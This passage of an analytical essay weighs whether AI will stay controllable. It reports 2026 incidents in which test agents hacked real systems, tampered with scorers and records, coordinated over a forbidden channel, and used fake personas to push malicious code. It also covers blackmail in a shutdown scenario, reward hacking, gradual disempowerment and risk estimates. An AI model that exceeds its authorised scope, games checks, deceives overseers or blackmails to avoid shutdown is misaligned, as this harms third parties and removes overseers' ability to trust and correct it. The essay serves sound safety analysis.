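METR estimates that about 60% of these agents focused mainly on the scorer and about 30% on solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes solutions more, calling attempts to look them up online "a primary driver" of the incident. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

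In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The transcripts support the second claim but give reason to doubt the first. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and another recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because it considered this manipulation. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did so.

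### Why the agents attacked

Excessive pursuit of the task explains most of this behaviour, but the task wasn't quite the one OpenAI had set. OpenAI wanted the agents to use the named flaw, but the agents pursued a passing score. OpenAI found a likely source in the research model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Such probing of forbidden parts of the system became more common over one of the training runs behind the model. The rewards encouraged the model to seek a pass by any means, which nobody had asked for.

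Human error contributed a great deal. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal tests, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also missed warnings. One of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board in late May, and in June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. These mistakes help to explain the agents' motive and opportunity, but they don't fully account for the attack, because the agents had to get round controls meant to isolate them.

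It is harder to assess how much of this behavior was imitation. The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and one asked another to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. They presumably learned these words, and much of their hacking, from human writing. But they also adapted to events that no text had described. When their virtual computers kept restarting, some agents suggested memory errors as the cause, others reported restarts that didn't fit that explanation, and one built a system to record what happened. Having learned such methods from human writing would not by itself explain why the agents used them here.

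The best candidate for a goal of the agents' own is helping each other. Some agents ended their runs, giving up any remaining chance of passing, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One reasoned that it "should obey collective". This goes beyond pursuing their own tasks too aggressively. OpenAI attributes it to the research model's training on exercises in which agents were supposed to cooperate, a habit the model carried over to settings where they weren't. These sacrifices are also evidence against a general instinct for self-preservation, at least in these agents. Most of them had already concluded that they were likely to fail, so by their own reckoning they had little to lose.

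METR's account has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. The figures on motives are therefore rough, but the attack is well documented, and OpenAI admits that its agents carried it out.

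### Real computers in a simulated test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found six where Claude had broken into real systems. These six runs involved three models and affected three organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the internet available.

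| Model | What happened | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. | It recognised that the system was real and carried on in all four. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen passwords to get further into a security company. | It noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation. |
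| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. | It concluded that the target was real and stopped. |

Human misconfiguration is the main explanation for these incidents. Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and given them a false description of where they were. It says it saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

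Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, which fits the internal model better than it fits Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5. A human security tester who found himself in a stranger's database would be expected to stop and call his employer. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 instead concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account from which to publish its package. It cited the year on the computers' calendars, correctly shown as 2026, as one reason for thinking it was in a simulation. Anthropic concedes that these efforts fell short of good behaviour whatever the model believed. Excessive pursuit of the task made the consequences of the faulty setup worse.

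The model that stopped was also the newest of the three. That is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents, which weren't a controlled comparison.

### The British tests

On 4 August two testing organisations reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models. It gave agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network and deliberately left them internet access, so the models didn't have to escape from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in all aimed at real people or organisations.

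Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. None of the other five models took any. Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos agent that kept working on the same plan, so they weren't all separate incidents.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Agents also left messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used.

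AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Imitation may have played a larger part in this case. In an attack discovered in 2024, fake accounts pressed the volunteer maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used piece of software, to share control of it with someone who then inserted a back door. The attack was widely discussed online, so a model trained on recent text would probably know the method. But the Mythos agent used it on people and software that it had researched itself, to solve the problem AISI had set. AISI describes the evidence on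 whether the agent realised that those people were real as mixed.

### Blackmail in an invented company

These incidents were accidental, so nobody had set up a comparison with one suspected cause removed. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published by Anthropic. They put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, they instructed the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning that aim, that an executive would shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

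Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models behaved safely when Lynch and colleagues removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, but many resorted to blackmail when only the threat was present. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

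Many readers objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails put the affair and the shutdown close together and left the model few other ways to protect itself, so blackmail was the obvious next event in the story. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Imitation is therefore a serious explanation for the blackmail, perhaps more so than for any of the 2026 incidents.

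In a version where Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it classified the situation as real and 6.5% of the time when it classified it as a test. This result doesn't fit well with the explanation that the model was simply completing a story, because it should then have blackmailed the executive at least as often when it classified the situation as a test.

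It is hard to tell from the study whether a model was pursuing a goal of its own or taking an assigned one too far, because a model told to promote American industry has a reason to avoid shutdown. Some models reacted to the threat alone, which is some evidence that they tend to protect themselves. Leike says newer Claude models almost never resort to such blackmail. The 2026 incidents show that AI can misbehave even when researchers haven't set a trap for it, but they don't confirm that it will commit blackmail to survive.

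### Zeal and malice

The 2026 evidence mostly suggests that agents went too far in pursuing their tasks, and that human mistakes created many of the opportunities to do so. Some people find this reassuring because the agents weren't rebelling. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But Hugging Face had to repair the same damage whether the agents hated it or were indifferent to it. Instrumental convergence explains why the two cases can look alike. An agent that wants to pass a test and one that wants to rule the world can both use stolen passwords and extra computers, and both can benefit from hiding what they have done. The agents in the July attack tried to falsify records of their own actions. METR found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the examples it saw were small trials. The agents were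 trying to deceive an automatic scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people, but the falsified records could also have misled a person who relied on them.

The distinction matters more for prevention. If an agent misbehaves because its task is impossible, developers can check beforehand that the task is possible or reward the agent for reporting that it is stuck. An agent with a lasting goal of its own might exploit the option to report or ignore it, and would still have the goal in its next task. Excessive zeal is still a serious fault in a system that people give millions of tasks, because some of those tasks will be impossible.

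### Rare, discovered and perhaps incoherent

Most runs involved no such behavior. In AISI's tests, 112 of 122 runs had no unsanctioned action, and Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. Claude presumably never came across a real outside system in most of Anthropic's runs, though, so that figure doesn't measure how likely it is to attack one when it has the chance. At OpenAI, only about 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. These agents weren't typical, since they had already chosen to use a forbidden channel, but it is notable how few resisted once other agents were taking part.

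In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it gives customers could reduce a model's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own result, and it covers only one test. If it is correct, much of the danger in July came from leaving out these existing protections.

People also discovered and stopped the incidents, though not always quickly. AISI shut down its tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, three days after the behaviour began. A large share of the agents at Hugging Face had already stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, when Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, the day its agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and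 the company found out in July because it went looking. The two affected organisations it had been able to contact hadn't noticed anything.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI caught the fault before the public could use the model, which gives some support to the view that AI can be controlled. But it had still failed to fix the fault two months after the attack, despite having strong reason to try. The episode adds little to what is known about motives, because a model could exceed its scope for any of the four reasons.

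A different argument against purposeful misbehaviour comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026). They asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. If an archer's arrows all land to the left of the target, she has a bias. If they scatter in every direction, she has high variance. For errors measured by squared distance,

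average error = bias² + variance,

and incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, whereas an AI that steadily pursued a bad goal would have low incoherence. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several of them the larger models were more incoherent. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

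However, incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has 1 of each. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though total error falls from 10 to 2. The measure also doesn't account for how much harm each error does.

In the July attack, the agents interfered with each other's work, and OpenAI writes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". They attacked another company to solve a problem that didn't exist. But hundreds of them also pursued the same purpose for days, divided up the work and shared their discoveries. In such a group, each agent's unreliability offers limited protection. If each of 700 agents had only a 1% chance of finding a way in, and their chances were independent, there would be about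 a 99.9% chance that at least one would succeed, and it could then tell the rest.

### What remains unproved

AI agents have acted outside their instructions. ExploitGym's instructions limited the agents to the named flaw, but some attacked Hugging Face after writing that doing so was unauthorised. The Anthropic and AISI cases are weaker evidence, because their instructions didn't set clear limits. A quarter of the OpenAI agents that METR classified had joined partly because another agent assigned them the work. Those agents were arguably following orders, but no person had authorised the orders, and the agent that first gave them was also acting outside its instructions.

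None of this establishes that present systems have lasting goals. Better evidence would be a model that pursued the same aim across unrelated tasks, put that aim ahead of its assigned work and protected it from its developers' attempts to change it. The July agents were mostly trying to get a passing score, and METR found few signs that they were trying to deceive people. METR did not investigate how their behaviour arose in training or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences in models' answers to hypothetical questions, but nobody has shown that those preferences drove any of these attacks.

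A tendency can last, though, even when no agent remembers anything. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board in early July. Within days, new agents running on the research model had built another. They hadn't read the old messages, but according to OpenAI, the model had learned to use such improvised channels during training, which also reinforced the habit. Each agent's plans ended with its run, but the habit remained in the model and was available to every agent OpenAI started from it.

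## Whether control that works now can last

After each of the known incidents of 2026, people still had control of the AI systems involved. But the claim that AI will always be controllable also covers every later year, and a small yearly risk of losing control can add up to a large one over a century.

### The arithmetic of lasting control

Suppose people have a probability *p* each year of permanently losing control of AI, and that the years are independent. The chance of keeping control for *n* years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for several made-up risks, including some that change over time.

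| Yearly risk of losing control for good | Chance of keeping control for 100 years | Chance of keeping it forever |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 0 |
| Always 1% | 37% | 0 |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles every 20 years | 41% | 0 |
| Starts at 1% and halves every 50 years | 58% | 48% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every 10 years | 86% | 86% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every year | 98% | 98% |

If advanced AI carries even a small risk of escaping human control, and that risk stays the same every year, people will almost certainly lose control eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of keeping control for 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000. Control could still last indefinitely if the risk fell fast enough, even if it never reached zero.

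The yearly risk of catastrophe must fall fast enough that its sum over all future time, *R*, is finite. If *R* is infinite, catastrophe is certain in the end. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) covers catastrophes that end civilisation, but the same mathematics applies to loss of control. The chance of never having a catastrophe is about e^(−*R*). In the last row of the table, *R* is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which comes to 2%, so that chance is e^(−0.02), or about 98%.

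*R* can be infinite even if the yearly risk falls towards zero. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so people would certainly lose control one day. But they would have about an 87% chance of keeping it for a million years, which most people would accept. "Always" is therefore a stricter standard than anyone needs in practice, though a constant 1% yearly risk fails the practical standard too.

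In another of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology makes the world more dangerous in proportion to (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time, while safety measures divide the danger by (1 + *t*)². If *k* is 0.5, the total risk over all time is finite and civilisation has a chance of surviving forever. If faster progress raises *k* to 1.5, the total becomes infinite and that chance drops to zero, even though the risk still falls each year. So AI becoming a little safer every year wouldn't show that control will last.

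Trammell and Aschenbrenner are fairly optimistic overall. They argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, so the yearly risk may rise for a while and then fall. They also argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the total risk. But if AI's abilities improved faster than the methods for controlling it, progress would be less balanced and closer to their example of the race.

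The simple formula also ignores the fact that the years aren't independent, since the same unknown facts about AI affect all of them. Suppose the yearly risk is either zero or 2%, with equal probability. The average is 1%, but the chance of keeping control for a century is about 57% instead of 37%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. The formula also ignores the fact that failures can cluster. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same model, one fault could affect them on the same day, and recovery would be much harder than if the failures came one at a time.

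Partial recovery also matters because *p* counts only permanent losses of control. Parliament eventually regained control of the East India Company, and people might likewise lose control of some AI systems and later regain it. People might also lose control too gradually for anyone to say which year it happened, whereas the formula assumes that the loss has a date.

### Losing control without a revolt

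*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if no AI rebels.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because they can't run without human work.
2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more of this work, including making decisions.
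3. Organisations that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't, so they hand over first the work and then the decisions.
4. Once institutions no longer need people, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make them do so.
5. AI pursues whatever the institutions already reward, such as profit or military strength, more effectively than people did, even where this harms people.
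6. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others, until people can no longer command resources or change what happens.

Suppose a bank uses AI to approve loans in a second, while its rival has a committee that takes a week. Customers move to the faster bank. The rival starts using AI too, and its committee approves whatever the AI recommends, because checking each case would take as long as before. Eventually the rival abolishes the committee, and young people stop training for a job that is disappearing. Ten years later, the AI has obeyed every instruction and the rival can still switch it off, but doing so would ruin the rival because it would have nobody left who could do the work.

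Kulveit and colleagues think similar pressures could affect whole economies. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Cafés sell people coffee because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, people might still live well on investments or state payments, but a growing share of the economy could serve other purposes. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy.

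Governments also listen to citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to oil-rich "rentier states", which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its believers usually disappeared with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after they were gone.

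One remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, although they suggest measuring it, for instance by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes.

People might lose control without suffering in any obvious way. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "incapacitation", in which people can't build good lives for themselves, from "disenfranchisement", in which humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation. He is writing about AI that seizes power, but gradual change could also bring disenfranchisement without incapacitation. A comfortable population might not notice or mind until the economy stopped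 serving its interests.

### Who would lose power

A critical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If developers solved alignment, the heads of the leading AI companies and governments would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost power, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. The likely result would therefore be extreme concentration of power in a few people. The response rates everyone losing power despite aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

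This criticism is persuasive about the ordinary case, in which somebody profits from each step and has a reason to stay in charge. It is not very comforting, because most people would lose their influence either way, but it matters to whether AI can always be controlled, because AI that a dozen people can direct is still under human control.

In the online discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even AI representatives fully aligned with the people they serve won't necessarily solve collective action problems. An honest adviser might correctly tell a president that every country would be better off if all of them slowed down, but that hers will lose if it slows down alone. She would still need an agreement that other countries would keep. According to the critical response, such agreements should be fairly easy with so few parties,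 especially if AI helps to negotiate them.

Ownership may also protect people less than the critical response suggests. If 1% of people's share of the world's wealth passed to AI systems each year, people would own only about 37% of the world's wealth after a century. This assumes that AI systems can own property, or that they run companies that nobody really supervises. Lawmakers could forbid AI systems from owning property. Unsupervised companies are harder to prevent, because shareholders who can't follow what their company is doing have little control over it, even if they own all of it.

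Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it. Yet people also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise lead to strikes, bans or new political parties long before AI can replace most workers. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity" and argues that the most serious disruption may come from it as well as from the technology.

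He is probably right that people won't give up their influence quietly. But a strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance has to come before people lose their economic value. This is a reason to doubt the critical response's advice to leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until its problems appear. Waiting would bring better information and better AI to help, but people might have less power to act on what they learned.

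### What history suggests

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which suggests that people can keep a dangerous technology under control for a long time. But 81 years is a short record for estimating small risks. Even if the yearly risk had been 3.6%, the chance of getting this far without a nuclear attack would have been about 5%. People have also been lucky. In 1961 a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one from exploding.

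Commercial aviation is a more encouraging case, because the chance of dying on a flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. If the yearly risk of losing control of AI started at 1% and fell at that rate, there would be an 86% chance of never losing control. But airlines learned from hundreds of crashes, and after each one the rest of the world was still able to investigate. Aeroplanes also don't become more capable unless engineers redesign them, and they don't look for weaknesses in new safety rules.

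An AI that could copy itself might be harder to recall than an aeroplane. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released a small number of rabbits for hunting, and within a few decades they had spread across much of the continent. A virus that scientists released in 1950 killed most of them, but the survivors' descendants became more resistant. Australians have limited the damage but have never got rid of the rabbits, which weren't trying to avoid control as an AI might. Unlike rabbits, today's most capable AI models need expensive computers, which makes them easier to find and switch off.

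Rulers have also lost power to the people who did their work. By the early eighth century, the Merovingian kings of the Franks had left the army and the treasury to their chief official, the mayor of the palace. They kept the throne until 751, when a mayor deposed the last Merovingian king and took his place. Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys and trained them as soldiers called Mamluks, partly because men without local families seemed more loyal. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years.

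These officials and soldiers wanted power for themselves, and there is no good evidence that present AI systems have lasting goals of this kind. The decline of Britain's landed aristocracy is closer to gradual disempowerment. When the Industrial Revolution began, the aristocrats held most of the country's wealth and controlled Parliament, but much of the new wealth went to factory owners and financiers. By 1911 the House of Lords had lost its veto over most laws. Many aristocratic families stayed rich, but they lost their dominance, mainly because the economy and the state depended on them less.

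These examples show that a legal right to command is weak protection when somebody else controls the army, the money or the expertise. They don't show how often rulers lose power this way, because people remember coups and pay little attention to armies that obey elected governments for centuries.

### What could lower the risk

Several things could make the yearly risk fall. In *Time of perils*, an online encyclopedia entry, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that the overall risk of catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries, if civilisation survives that long. One of his reasons is that wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters, but this doesn't obviously help with AI. For that, people would need methods of control that improve along with the systems.

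Yann LeCun argued on the Lex Fridman podcast that every technological breakthrough leads to countermeasures (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). He expects a person's AI assistant to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the podcast. They found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and both consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. In the arithmetic above, these two questions largely determine how *p* changes over time and which failures count towards it.

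Mathematical proofs could provide more lasting protection, because a correct proof that a small program blocks certain actions does not weaken over time. But people have to check that it still applies whenever they change the program or the computer it runs on. They also have to put existing fixes into use. In autumn 2026 OpenAI disclosed a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They didn't release a new version at the time, so people kept using the faulty one.

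People can also decide not to build some systems. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a human, and many countries forbid it. However, human cloning is easy to give up because it offers little profit or military advantage. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should attempt this yet. The most capable AI would be much more tempting than human cloning or gene editing. For now, only a few organisations can afford to train it, which makes an agreement not to build it easier to enforce, but this advantage will shrink if training becomes cheaper.

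### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have shown they can pause some of their work, at least briefly. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause covered part of the company's training and lasted two weeks, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of the company's riskier training and a halt to outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

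OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, according to its account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors noticing. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

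This was a good use of defensive AI, since the agents found weaknesses before a less cooperative system could use them. But the same skills would help an attacker, and OpenAI's repairs need independent checks. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this.

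Almost all the benefit of a pause has to come from making later years safer, as OpenAI's repairs may have done. If the risk were 1% a year, 11 days without any risk would avoid only about 0.03 percentage points of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related argument that if technological progress stopped at a level that carries some risk, that risk would continue every year and eventually lead to catastrophe.

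The pauses are weak evidence about whether companies can stop under competition. Kulveit and colleagues predict that organisations which resist the pressure to hand over work to AI will lose to those that don't. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped for a few weeks at most, after incidents that had embarrassed them both, and each decided for itself when to start again. Stopping for a year while a rival with no recent incident kept training would be a much harder test. Withdrawing AI that other people depend on would be harder still. OpenAI interrupted its own training and research, but no hospital or government had to give up a system it couldn't work without.

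## How the assumptions change an estimate of risk

The size of the risk partly determines whether a long pause or an expensive safety programme is justified. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate that risk step by step. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems would permanently take power from practically all of humanity without anyone intending it, and that this would be a catastrophe.

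### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He gives each step a probability assuming all the earlier steps have happened, so he can multiply the probabilities together.

| Step | Probability | Product so far | Belief that would make the step impossible |
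|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% | AI can never be an agent. |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% | Tools will always do the job as well. |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% | Advanced AI always has good goals. |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% | Advanced AI always has good goals, or people always stop it early. |
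| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% | People can always regain control. |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. | 95% | 5.1% | AI would always rule well. |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he left the figures for the steps unchanged.

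Steps 1 and 2 are about agency. Much of Carlsmith's doubt about step 2 comes from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do most of the work, as Drexler proposed. Steps 3 and 4 are mainly about the AI's goals, and step 5 is about control. These categories overlap, because Carlsmith thinks a system's abilities and how closely people monitor it also affect whether it seeks power in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reorganises his argument into separate claims about misaligned goals, power-seeking and disempowerment. In that version, someone who assumes AI will always be benevolent rejects the claim that capable systems will develop goals that conflict with people's, and someone who assumes it will always be controllable rejects the claim that their power-seeking will lead to permanent disempowerment.

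If any one of the six steps has a probability of zero, the whole product is zero, even if the other five are certain. The assumption of benevolence can remove the risk at two of these steps. Either a good AI never seeks power over people, or it does and governs so well that losing power to it isn't a catastrophe. Carlsmith discusses the second possibility and doubts that minds would converge on a goal because it is right. He points out that a program trained to lose at chess won't come to see the "objective rightness" of winning as it becomes more intelligent. He also thinks sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but wants people to choose this knowingly.

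### What doubt does to a zero

Few people are completely certain that AI will never be an agent. Suppose someone is 90% confident of it and thinks that if she is wrong, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Her overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20% = 2%.

She thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, but a 2% risk is far more than most people would accept from a new power station. The same calculation applies to someone who is 90% confident that AI will always be controllable or always be benevolent. To lower her estimate to one in a million without changing the 20%, she would need to be 99.9995% confident.

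Holding several reassuring beliefs at once lowers an estimate of risk, but perhaps by less than it seems to. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI will have no agency, 90% confident that it would be controllable if it did, and 90% confident that it would be benevolent if people lost control. The chance that all three beliefs are wrong is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. That figure is right only if learning they were wrong about agency wouldn't change their confidence in the other two beliefs. If they held all three because they thought machines only do what people put into them, being wrong about agency should make them much less confident in the others. If their confidence in each fell to 50%, the chance that all three are wrong would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

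People who assign a possibility zero probability also can't learn from evidence for it. Suppose an incident is five times as likely if AI can have agency as if it can't. After seeing it, the person who was 90% confident that AI has no agency should be about 64% confident, and her estimate of the risk should rise from 2% to about 7%. Someone who started out certain that AI has no agency would still be certain after a hundred such incidents.

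Researchers can still reasonably leave AI takeover out of a model, for example one of how chatbots will affect call-centre wages over the next three years. But the absence of a takeover in such a model isn't evidence that a takeover won't happen.

### Objections to multiplying guesses

Carlsmith calls his figures subjective and unstable, and says people should hold them "very lightly". When he used low guesses at every step, his estimate was about 1%, and high guesses gave about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

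Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also make an estimate too low. People are reluctant to call anything almost certain, so a forecaster who never goes above 90% could split an event that is sure to happen into 20 steps and give it a 12% chance. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith tested his own six-step argument by compressing it into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

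It is also hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to keep safe, and each of six steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 40% chance if it is easy. The chance of all six steps is 53% in the hard case and 0.4% in the easy one, which averages to about 27%. Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to keep safe, so the later steps should get higher probabilities. Someone who forgets this and gives every step the average probability of 65% will get only 7.5%.

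Other considerations suggest that Carlsmith's figure might be too high. He describes his argument as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future like this are generally wrong. He also discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about AI. On the other hand, his six steps leave out some catastrophes, such as AI giving the wrong people power, so even a perfect estimate for those steps would not cover all the risk from AI.

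A single direct guess about the whole outcome would have these problems too. It would depend on the same judgements about agency, goals and control, but nobody else could see them. Carlsmith's calculation is useful mainly because a critic can say which of the six figures she rejects, and why.

### Where experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, including academics, engineers and safety researchers, on how strongly they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters of beliefs. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation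 and control.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly. | 35% |

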